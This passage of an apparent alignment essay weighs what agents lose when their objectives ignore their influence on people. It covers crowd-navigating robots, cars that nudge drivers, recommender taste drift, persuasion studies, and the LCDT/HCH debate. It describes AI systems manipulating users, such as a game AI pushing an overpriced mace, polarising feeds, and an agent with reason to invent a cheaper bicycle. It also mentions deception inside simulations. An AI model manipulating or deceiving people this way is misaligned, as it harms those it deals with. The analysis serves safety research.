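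The separate planner's caution made it less safe. When it couldn't find a way through the crowd, it tended to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. A simpler planner, which moved straight ahead and slowed down for anyone in the way, was safe on every run but made no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, close to shoulder to shoulder, the joint planners consistently failed too. Human operators with a remote control did better than all the autonomous planners.

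### Merging in front of someone

Driving poses a similar problem. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observe that autonomous cars traditionally predict other drivers' paths and stay out of their way, which makes them defensive. Their planner works out how a human driver would respond to each thing the car might do:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x,u_R)\approx\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

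Here *x* is the current situation, $u_R$ is the car's next few moves, $u_H$ is the human driver's, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are what the car and the driver each try to maximise. The researchers estimated $R_H$ from human driving. A path-cut car would replace $u_H^*(x,u_R)$, the driver's response to the moves the car is considering, with the driver's response to a default plan. That response would be the same for every option the car considered.

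In a poster on the work, Sadigh and colleagues show that a car merges behind a human driver if its planner treats the human as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if it anticipates that the human will brake. In another scene, the car blocks two lanes so that the driver moves into a third. At an intersection, it reverses slightly to get the human to go first. The planner found this move by searching for actions that would change what the other driver did, without anyone having programmed reversing as a signal.

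Ten people then drove alongside the planner in a simulator. They moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted. The researchers rewarded the car in these tests for influencing the human, such as by getting them to slow down, so the results are good evidence that a car can influence drivers but weaker evidence that doing so saves time. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later found that planning for the driver's response was more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle.

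The 2018 planner can also test a driver before relying on them. It inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go, and this kind of probing revealed drivers' styles and attentiveness significantly better than passive observation. Probing works by getting the driver to react, so a path-cut car would have no reason to try it.

### A forecast for each plan

These planners need a *conditional* forecast, which gives the probability of a driver's path given both what has happened so far and what the car is about to do, p(path | past, car's plan). An ordinary forecast uses only what has happened so far, p(path | past).

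Suppose a driver in the next lane slows down 5% of the time if the car stays in its lane and 80% of the time if the car starts to merge, and cars in this position merge one time in ten. An ordinary forecast averages the two cases and gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated for traffic as a whole, but it makes merging look far riskier than it is. A path-cut car whose default action is to stay in its lane would do slightly worse, because it would use 5%.

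*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) explains that conditional forecasts create a circular problem, because the car needs a forecast to choose its plan but the forecast depends on the plan. The paper's method generates many candidate plans, simulates how the other drivers would respond to each, and uses those simulations to choose what to do.

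A planner that learns from recorded traffic can have a conditional forecast for every plan and still be wrong about its influence on other drivers. Drivers often merge because someone has already left a gap. A model trained on those recordings may learn that other cars tend to slow down when a car merges, and then overestimate how many would slow down *because* it merged.

### Putting a plate next to someone

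In the driving scenes, the car mostly influenced people for its own convenience. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studies influence that helps two partners do better together. It uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup.

They changed the scoring so that ordinary play would be inefficient. In one task, a soup was worth double if the human delivered it, and in another, it was worth double if it contained only tomatoes. They trained the agent on 25 recordings of people playing with each other, none of which showed anyone successfully influencing a partner to do the new tasks. The agent had to combine behaviours it had seen separately. For instance, some players had left a plate on a counter, and others had picked up a nearby plate.

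Ten people played with the trained agents, with 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of method and kitchen layout. One agent learned to put a plate near its partner, who then dropped an onion and plated the soup. That agent scored higher on average than both the agents trained to imitate people and the one trained by playing with other artificial agents.

In a second experiment, an improved version of the agent estimated its partner's strategy and blocked the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes. It also beat the alternatives. To find out why, Hong and colleagues paired all the agents with a program that picked onions whatever its partner did, and they all scored about the same. This control sets the mediated part, M, close to zero, and the agent's advantage disappears with it. This is unusually direct evidence that the agent gained by influencing its partner rather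 than by cooking better.

A study of ten players in a simple game doesn't establish how large the gain would be elsewhere. Blocking someone's path is also an unusual way to help them. A person who knew that tomatoes were worth more could say so, but these agents could only move and handle objects. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability to influence people would make them perform worse if the agent had the wrong objective.

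### How large is the gap now?

These experiments used robots and planners that are now old. Recent driving results suggest that ignoring influence does little harm on most roads but more in a few difficult situations. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Driving is a Game* that lightweight rule-based planners are nearly perfect in routine driving but still struggle with lane changes and merges in dense traffic. Their own planner starts with ordinary forecasts and several candidate paths for the car. It then repeatedly adjusts the probability of each vehicle's paths to fit what the others are likely to do.

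The planner did 11% better than the best existing planners on highly interactive lane changes in a simulator, though other differences between them may account for some of that gain. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most prediction models still don't take the car's intended path into account, and that highly accurate forecasts have brought only marginal benefits for interactive planning.

The evidence on walking robots is less favourable to the cafeteria result. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a study with 80 people at two sites, one in the United States and one in France. Pairs of participants carried blocks across a cramped room to build towers while a robot moved between the same tables. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people:

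- it didn't perceive people at all
- it assumed that people would stay where they were
- it assumed that people would continue at the same speed and in the same direction
- it used a neural network that included the robot in a joint forecast
- it planned the robot's and people's paths together, on the assumption that they would cooperate

The version that assumed cooperation did no better than the simpler ones. People often didn't return the robot's cooperation, and performance suffered when they didn't. The cafeteria result can still hold, since two people busy with a task in a tight space may have less room and less reason to step aside than people queuing for lunch. But this result suggests that modeling influence helps only if the model correctly predicts how the people near the robot will respond.

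Freezing seems less common now, though it is hard to say by how much. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that aligns itself with the flow of a crowd. In 20 trials in a busy science museum, often among about ten people, the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. A supervisor walked with the robot and held its handle throughout, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, so it is unclear whether the robots would cope with crowds denser than those they met in development.

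### Counting on people to yield

A planner that models its influence on people can also exploit it. Trautman considered a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, but rejected it because the robot would be "obnoxious", aggressive and potentially dangerous. He preferred the joint model because it gives neither side priority. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that cars were becoming more aggressive as planners accounted for how drivers would react, and proposes building courtesy into what the car optimises. In the study by Stratton and colleagues, when the robot got around more efficiently, it was often at the expense of people's own efficiency and comfort.

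Overestimating influence can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose merging ahead of another car is worth 5 if its driver slows down and −100 if not, while waiting is worth 0. Merging is better than waiting only if the probability that the driver will slow down is above about 95%.

| True chance that the driver slows down | Car assumes the driver won't slow down | Car assumes a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
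| 99% | waits, 0 | merges, 3.95 |
| 90% | waits, 0 | merges, −5.5 |

The car that ignores its influence misses a small gain with the more obliging driver but avoids a larger expected loss with the other, although most drivers of that second kind would have let it in. This caution isn't always safe, as the cafeteria shows, but a car at a merge can usually wait.

Distelzweig and colleagues address the problem by checking the model of influence against what drivers actually do. For each driver, the planner estimates the probability *c* that its interactive forecast explains that driver's movements better than the original one. It then changes the weight *w* of each candidate path according to how well the path scores, R:

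$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{\,cR}$$

If a driver doesn't respond as expected, *c* falls towards zero, the weights barely change, and the planner goes back to the cautious forecast. This protects against a driver who has already shown signs of not yielding, but does little against one who behaves predictably until the last moment.

Some researchers remove people's reactions to the robot from their tests. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) tests its robot in a standard simulator where 20 simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot. According to the paper, this prevents the robot from exploiting people's cooperation by navigating too aggressively. This is close to a deliberate path cut, but the cut is in the simulated world rather than the agent. The simulated crowd has only about 0.14 people per square metre, so there is much more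 room to go round them than there was in the cafeteria. A test like this also can't measure what a robot would gain from people who make room for it.

### From robots to path-cut agents

In most of these systems, engineers left out influence because it was hard to model. Forecasting first and planning afterwards avoids the circular problem, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) noted that most navigation algorithms still had no model of how people and robots jointly avoid collisions. The experiments therefore measure what robots and cars lose when influence is left out, but not whether leaving it out would make an agent less manipulative.

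How far the result carries over depends on which influences on people the designers make the robot ignore. An LCDT robot could freeze in the same way, because where people walk is their own decision. A robot with a path-specific objective could also freeze if the objective treats people's positions as delicate, as in the ice-cream example. If the designers mark only people's political opinions as delicate, the robot can still predict that someone will step aside, and the cafeteria results don't apply to it.

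A robot can also detect within a second or so whether somebody has moved and then replan, which limits how long a bad forecast matters. An assistant that misjudges how its advice will affect someone's career may never find out. But an assistant can often give a useful answer without any response from the user, whereas a robot in a full corridor can't move until somebody else does.

The default action matters here too, but differently than in the flood example. Suppose the three friends in the corridor will part if the robot keeps walking and stay together if it stops. If the default is stopping, a path-cut robot predicts that they will stay together, so it stops. If the default is walking at a normal speed, it predicts a gap and walks on, and the gap opens. Unlike a flood warning, walking is useful apart from its effect on people, so it is still worthwhile when the robot assumes the gap will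 open whatever it does.

But the robot would expect the same gap at any speed. If arriving sooner earns more reward, it will go as fast as it can, and the friends may not have time to move. Its designers would have to limit it to a speed that people can react to.

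## For which tasks does ignoring people cost little?

A robot in a full corridor can't move until people react to it, but many tasks depend much less on people's reactions. In some of them, an agent that ignores its influence on people could score almost as well as one that plans for it. The best evidence comes from a simulated news service on which Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective.

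### A recommender with no credit for changing tastes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built the simulation for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues used, there are ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works like this:

1. The simulation draws users at random, and draws loyal types more often.
2. A small neural network picks an article type for each user.
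3. The user clicks with a probability that depends on how much that type of user currently likes that type of article. A click earns a reward of 1.
4. Users who click become more loyal to the service. All users, whether or not they click, become slightly fonder of the kind of article they have just seen.

Each network learns from its users' clicks, which trains it only to get the current recommendation right. Every ten steps, *population-based training* also replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. A network that has already made its users more predictable will score well and get copied, so this process can favour networks that change people, even though no network plans ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that adding population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further.

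Farquhar and colleagues marked preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, and applied the cut only to the score that decides which networks to copy. They tried all three methods described earlier for estimating the natural distribution, using random recommendations as the policy baseline.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the change in preferences by the end of training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same as without the cut, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15%.

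So the system lost almost nothing from the cut, but the improvement was only partial. Preferences kept drifting, as they did even when the system picked articles at random, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing people the same topics.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which rotates the networks between separate copies of the user population so that no network benefits from the changes it causes in users. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, rotation slowed the drift at first but increased it by the end, apparently because it made the networks more accurate.

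### Why accuracy held up

A recommender can get most of its clicks by matching the tastes people already have. In this simulation, showing someone their favourite topic is the best way to get a click today, and it also strengthens the taste that will produce a click tomorrow. A network that gets no credit for strengthening tastes is therefore likely to make much the same choices, and it still gets the extra clicks that result.

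The cut was also small. It didn't affect the networks' ordinary learning from clicks, nor did it affect loyalty, whose update rate in these experiments is ten times that of preferences. A recommender could still get much of the benefit of influencing users.

An example from Koen Holtman shows how much more a recommender can lose when the best plan depends on changing someone's tastes. He gives it in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A service suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They click on a post about cats with probability 50% and on a first post about pandas with probability 40%. But after reading one panda post, they click on every later one. The expected number of clicks is:

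| Plan | Path-cut agent's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The path-cut agent shows cats and gets less than half the clicks it could have had. In a less benign case of the same kind, the polarising recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* accepts worse results early on to get more clicks later. A cut that worked would prevent those later clicks, and most people would welcome that.

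A stronger recommender may lose more by ignoring its influence on people. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training increased the drift only in networks with accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that weaker ones weren't good enough to exploit their influence. Commercial services that plan for long-term effects on users may lose even more.

Real services also can't read every user's preferences directly, as the simulation's designers can. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* describes two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics.

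A service has to combine clicks from many people to estimate what such users originally thought. Holtman points out that this makes it hard to separate opinions before a recommendation from opinions after it. Carey and colleagues suggest learning from users who each saw only one post, which would solve this problem but leave much less training data. Holtman thinks recommendations could become much worse as a result, whether the service measures profit or user satisfaction.

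### When a low cost is a bad sign

An agent can also lose little from a cut because the cut has failed to change what the agent does. Armstrong and Gorman explain how this could happen in a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The game's AI chooses an opponent for each new player. If a much better player with an expensive weapon beats the new player, the new player may credit the weapon and buy one.

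To prevent this, designers could have the AI predict what players would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did at the start. Suppose two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. Losing to the flashy sword changes only how the player ranks the swords. Using the original ranking, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it has no reason to show off the expensive one.

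With an equally expensive mace in place of the flashy sword, watching an expert use the weapon also teaches the player to fight with it, so the player's skill and ranking change together.

| Situation | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses to a sword | weapons equal | sword | sword |
| Loses to a mace | mace better | mace | mace |
| Case the AI has to predict | weapons equal | mace | never observed |

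The AI's records fit two rules equally well. Players may buy the weapon they rank highest, or the weapon they have learned to use. If the AI learns the second rule, restoring the original ranking makes no difference, and the AI keeps pushing the mace.

More data may not solve this, because the missing case is so unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is more powerful and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then decide how to treat every player based on this one person.

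Tom Everitt, who worked on the design they criticise, replied that the influence was a side effect, which he and his co-authors had never meant to rule out. They adopted the longer name "instrumental control incentive" to make that clear. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Armstrong's description seems more useful for the player, who has bought an overpriced mace whether or not the agent meant to manipulate them.

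Under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition, even an objective that rewards only random behaviour creates an incentive for influence if that behaviour changes people's preferences.

Krueger and colleagues observed a similar effect of correlation in a much simpler test. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a whole point more in the next. The agent learns by Q-learning and counts only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. In three of five runs, it instead cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it tends to be cooperating when it receives the bonus for having cooperated in the previous round, and it partly credits that bonus to its current choice instead of its previous one.

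If the game company turned on the cut and sold as many maces as before, it should therefore suspect that the cut had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues' result is more reassuring because they measured preferences as well as accuracy and found that preferences changed less.

### Tasks with people on the sidelines

Ignoring its influence on people should reduce an agent's performance least when people neither supply the reward nor have to do anything for the agent to earn it. Holtman expects LCDT to work well when a sensor or software provides the reward and people are only bystanders. The agent may predict the bystanders' behavior badly, but this hardly affects its score. Checking a mathematical proof by computer and tuning the layout of a chip are plausible examples of such tasks.

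Bystanders can still matter if their reactions affect what the sensors measure. Suppose an agent controls the heating in a greenhouse, and its reward is the value of the crop. A warm schedule is worth 100. A hot one would be worth 104 with the vents closed, but half the time the heat leads a worker to open them, which lowers the crop's value by 10. The hot schedule is therefore worth 99 on average. A path-cut agent with the warm schedule as its default assumes the vents will stay closed, so it expects 104 and chooses the hot schedule.

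The mistake loses only 1, because the worker can't affect the crop much. If opening the vents let in frost and lost 60, the hot schedule would be worth 74, and the same mistake would lose 26. Designers can't tell that a cut will lose little just from seeing that nobody in the building gives the agent orders.

Ignoring influence on people can also be harmless when they choose before the agent's action could affect them. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman describes a robot footballer shooting from so close that the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the ball move. The shot can't affect the goalkeeper's choice, so LCDT has no link to delete and the robot plays like any other causal planner. A one-time sealed-bid auction is similar. If the same players meet again, though, the goalkeeper can learn from earlier shots, and an LCDT robot would ignore that when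 choosing how to shoot.

### Simulating a person who consults copies of themselves

Imitation is the other kind of task where an agent loses little by ignoring its influence on people. If the agent is scored on how closely its answer matches an expert's, the expert doesn't need to react to the agent at all. The agent can even give a warning that it would have no reason to plan for itself, because an expert who cared about the result would have given one.

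Shimi and Hubinger base their main argument that LCDT agents could be competitive on an ambitious version of this, in which the agent would simulate *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answering a question can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can pass parts on to further copies, and so on. The agent predicts the answer that the whole arrangement would produce and gives it.

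As in the simple matching test described earlier, LCDT has no link to delete here. It also prevents one way of cheating. If the agent can edit its own internal model of HCH, a causal planner might make the simulated humans always give the same answer, because that is easy to match. An LCDT agent doesn't expect its edits to affect those humans' decisions, so it has no reason to make those edits.

Shimi distinguishes the simulator's goal from the simulated person's goal. The simulator may have to work out the long-term consequences of an action because the person would consider them, but it uses them only to predict the person's choice. Its answer can still be deceptive if the person's would have been. Hubinger is fairly confident that HCH would be honest, but Shimi is less confident.

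Joe Collman objected that a good enough simulation of HCH would itself contain agents. If a change to the simulation would improve the final answer partly by changing what the simulated people decide, the LCDT agent will ignore that part of the improvement, so it will misjudge which changes are worth making. Hubinger accepted this as a real concern. He suggested that the agent would try to simulate people without using agents, which might be safer, but acknowledged that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

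Collman doubts that such a simulation could avoid counting as an agent. If it gives the same output as a person for every input, it behaves like an agent as a whole, whatever its parts are. Designers could let LCDT treat it as a collection of non-agent parts, but treating real humans the same way would remove their protection. So a definition of "agent" broad enough to protect people seems likely to cover the simulation too.

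Collman mentions that simulating a person only for a limited range of inputs might avoid the problem, since the restricted version may not count as an agent. This makes LCDT more plausible for narrow tasks, such as predicting how a radiologist would label a scan, than for simulating a hierarchy of people thinking through hard problems.

Holtman warns that HCH could also magnify mistakes. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Collman thinks this may be manageable if the model of the humans accounts for its own unreliability, so that the final answer is uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Even if an agent loses nothing by ignoring its influence on people, it may be a poor substitute for one that solves the problem directly.

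### Estimating the loss before building the agent

A designer can get a rough idea of what a cut will cost by working through these steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram and mark everything the cut will cover. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that the right nodes and arrows are often ambiguous, so try more than one reasonable drawing. If the agent's best action changes from one to another, treat any estimate of the loss with suspicion.
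2. Trace the paths from the agent's action to its reward. If every path runs through the part of a person that the cut covers, expect the agent to learn nothing useful, as in the betting game that Sahbane and colleagues studied. If no path does, the cut will cost nothing, but the agent had no control incentive there to remove.
3. For the paths in between, estimate M, the value that people's responses add to each action. Carey and colleagues note that a control incentive corresponds to a nonzero average natural indirect effect, so methods from medical statistics can help. For decisions that unfold over several steps, this will usually need a simulator.
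4. Compare M for the truly best action and for the one the agent would choose, which gives the upper limit on the loss derived earlier. In the first greenhouse example, the limit is 5 and the actual loss is 1.
5. List the rare situations in which people's responses matter most, such as emergencies, and repeat the estimate for each. An average over ordinary days would make a flood warning look almost worthless.
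6. Check that somebody can observe or estimate the delicate state, and count any training data the design has to give up as part of the cost.
7. Train small versions with and without the cut, and measure both their scores and how much people change. Include a random agent to show how much change happens anyway. If neither the score nor the people's behaviour differs, look for a proxy like the player's skill with a mace. Then repeat the test with a more capable agent, which may be better at using its influence.

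## Would such agents lose out to ones that plan for their influence?

A path-cut agent could lose customers by being worse at what they want, as the tutors were when their training ignored the student's later test. Even if it pleased its users, it could earn its owner less, because influence itself is profitable. A social media company can sell more advertising if its feed gets people to open the app more often, whether or not they are glad to be there.

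The two kinds of loss call for different responses. Only a better design can make up for worse service. But if a company loses money because its product no longer pushes people into things they would rather not do, the safeguard is working, and the question is whether the company can afford the loss. Commercial experiments rarely separate the two kinds of loss, because good service and compulsion both bring users back sooner.

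### How much feeds gain by planning ahead

The clearest live comparison comes from Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, tested new ranking systems for search results, related images and notifications. The control systems ranked items only by users' predicted immediate reactions. The new ones also gave an item credit for what users did later in their visit.

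Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, went further and trained an agent to bring people back (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). Eight models predict reactions such as likes, comments and watch time, and the agent chooses how much weight each prediction gets in the ranking. It learns to minimise the time until the user next opens the app, added up over many visits. The researchers randomly divided users between this agent and a standard search method for setting the same weights. The agent's advantage took about 100 days to level off.

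*SWIM* (2026) describes a later test in which Kuaishou replaced the component that chooses between whole lists of videos with one trained on what happens over a session. The test ran for a week on 5% of traffic.

| Live test | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest search | Share of searches that lead to a significant action | 0.25% |
| Pinterest related images | Visits with at least one meaningful action | 0.15% |
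| Pinterest notifications | Weekly users | 0.11% |
| Kuaishou, agent trained on return times | How often people open the app | 0.45% |
| Kuaishou, agent trained on return times | Daily users | 0.2% |
| Kuaishou, session-trained lists | Time in the app | 0.35% |

These gains are tiny for each user but large for the company. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend over two hours a day on the app. An extra 0.35% of that time is about 25 seconds a day per user, or 2.8 million hours a day in total if every user got the new system.

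Planning accounts for only part of the Kuaishou agent's gain, since the agent also differed from the standard method in other ways. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of planning beyond the user's next visit in a simulator built from real usage records. A simple version of the agent that counted only the next return had an average return time of 2.001 days. Counting later returns as well reduced this to 1.961 days, and the researchers' other improvements reduced it to 1.892. The first reduction accounted for a little over a third of the total improvement.

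The live tests on YouTube can't show how much planning helped, because none of them turned it off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists these tests, which Chen and colleagues reported in 2019. The best-known change raised viewing time by 0.85%. But the tests compared versions of the learning method that differed, for instance, in how they corrected for an earlier recommender having chosen the videos in the training data.

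Many recommenders work without much planning. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), the models that pick candidate items from a large catalogue typically learn to predict only the next item. Even some well-known systems that use reinforcement learning mostly learn to agree with an existing ranking model. One reason is that planning is technically hard, because feedback is sparse and there is no reliable way to evaluate a new system before users see it. The disadvantage of not planning may therefore grow as planning methods improve.

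None of the control systems in these tests was a path-cut agent. They all counted clicks or similar reactions, and a click is a decision a person makes in response to a post. An LCDT recommender, which would expect the same clicks whatever it showed, would lose far more than half a percent. A recommender that only held users' tastes fixed could still predict clicks, and if its designers left loyalty out of the cut, as Farquhar and colleagues did, it could plan to bring people back. It would probably lose less than the gains in the table.

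Some of the gain does come from changing tastes, though. In another Pinterest test, Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with something outside their existing interests. Saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The stated aim was to help people develop new interests so that they would keep using the service. Many users would presumably welcome this, but a company would have the same reason to do it even if they didn't.

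### What persuasion is worth

In some markets, such as advertising, fundraising and sales, customers pay for persuasion. A path-cut agent can hardly compete there, because the cut removes what these customers are paying for.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems are. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

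In the last experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. A charity choosing between the two would readily choose the AI, but donations couldn't exceed £1, so the experiment doesn't establish what such an agent would earn in ordinary fundraising.

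Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. A follow-up on donations after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading matters a great deal to a political party trying to change minds well before an election, but much less to a seller, who needs only one decision and has the money by the end of the conversation.

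Shops may provide the best evidence of commercial value. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports randomised trials of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Across 85 shopping sites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent. It performed about as well as human sales staff at 1.8% of their cost per conversation.

That 10% is many times larger than the gains from planning in the feeds, but it comes from comparing an agent with no agent. A shop assistant can raise sales by answering questions about sizes or by talking people into things they don't need. Returns, cancellations and complaints stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance, which suggests that customers didn't regret their purchases much more than usual. So the trial is good evidence that responding to customers is valuable, but weaker evidence that manipulating them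 is.

Covert political persuasion looks much less valuable. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

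| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between getting someone to receive a message and getting them to accept it. AI systems have become very good at the second. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, all of whom had agreed to take part.

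*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. This fits the political evidence but seems too strong as a general claim, given the sales trial. Influence appears to help when an agent already has someone's attention and needs one decision from them. In those markets, a path-cut agent would be at a serious disadvantage. A general chatbot that occasionally discusses politics would lose very little.

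### Agents that write and buy for their users

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both on sale in late 2026, send emails and make purchases for their users. They are a useful test case because users often want them to influence other people. The table covers an LCDT agent, which ignores its effect on everyone's decisions, including its user's.

| Task | Whose response matters | What the agent loses |
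|---|---|---|
| Buy a named item at a fixed price | almost nobody's | little |
| File receipts | almost nobody's | little |
| Arrange a meeting | the people invited | any reason to ask when they are free |
| Chase a refund | the company's staff | any reason to write to them |
| Report a changed flight | the user | any reason to tell them |
| Haggle over a price | the seller | any sense of which offers will succeed |

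When haggling, such an agent can do worse than if it stayed silent. Suppose a user would pay up to £200 for a second-hand bicycle, the seller is asking £180, and the agent makes one offer. If its default action is to pay the asking price, it assumes that the seller will accept whatever it offers.

| Offer | Chance that the seller accepts | True expected gain | Gain the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
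| £180 | 100% | £20 | £20 |
| £160 | 90% | **£36** | £40 |
| £140 | 50% | £30 | £60 |
| £100 | 5% | £5 | **£100** |

The best offer is £160, but the agent offers £100 and almost certainly doesn't get the bicycle. Changing the default doesn't help. If the agent assumes any fixed chance of acceptance above zero, the lowest offer looks best, because only the price varies. If it assumes the seller will refuse everything, it has no preference between offers.

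These losses make the service worse, so users would notice them quickly and could switch to another agent. The number of affected tasks may also grow. An LCDT agent can buy from a web page as long as its model doesn't label the page as an agent. If shops replace their pages with negotiating sales agents, the same purchase will depend on another agent's decisions, which LCDT also treats as fixed.

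An agent built to ignore only its influence on the user's own preferences would be far more competitive. It would offer £160 for the bicycle, write to the airline and arrange the meeting. It would also have a reason to tell the seller about a cheaper bicycle that doesn't exist. The user would get a capable agent that isn't trying to change what they want, but everyone else the agent deals with would lose that protection.

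### A precise rule or a useful agent

LCDT was known to be bad at tasks like these when it was proposed. It was defended for a different use, and the argument over that use is directly relevant to whether anyone would choose to build such agents.

In a later discussion, Hubinger argued that *myopia*, an agent's disregard for certain consequences of its actions, is a more natural target than obedience to humans. He said we already know how to build myopic optimisers if we don't care about competitiveness, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimiser that obeys humans at any level of ability. LCDT also shows that specifying myopia is at most as hard as specifying what counts as an agent. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but he expected the result to be too broken to do anything useful.

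Both could be right, because a rule can be easy to state and still produce a useless agent. Hubinger deliberately leaves competitiveness out of his claim about specification. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, he relies for competitiveness on agents that imitate HCH, the hierarchy of people consulting copies of themselves. Such an agent would write the refund email because those people would.

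Collman replied that LCDT then looks like a wrapper around a simulation. The simulation produces the useful results, and most of the original problems, including deception, now arise inside it.

Another commenter raised a problem with tasks that take several steps. If an LCDT agent assumes it will do nothing after its current action, it has no reason to gather background information, because it doesn't expect to use it. If it assumes it will keep making decisions in much the same way, it can plan over long periods again, which is part of what the designers wanted to limit. Shimi accepted that this is a difficulty for an agent that solves problems directly, and again pointed to simulation as the better use.

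Collman's argument seems stronger for agents that act directly. The refund and bicycle examples need no exotic assumptions, and LCDT fails at both. Imitation is more promising, but imitating ordinary experts may not be enough against rivals that outperform them. An agent that perfectly reproduced the elite debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues would move opinions by about 8 points, while its competitors moved them by about 14. HCH is supposed to be more capable than any single person, so it might close that gap, but only if it can be simulated accurately with a reasonable amount of computation.

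### Influence that nobody chose

Competition can favour influence even if no company wants to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for engagement as it happens, the kind of reward that made changing Bob worthwhile. A company that improves its usual measure of success may therefore end up with a more manipulative product, and a competitor that removes the incentive to influence users will score worse on the same measure.

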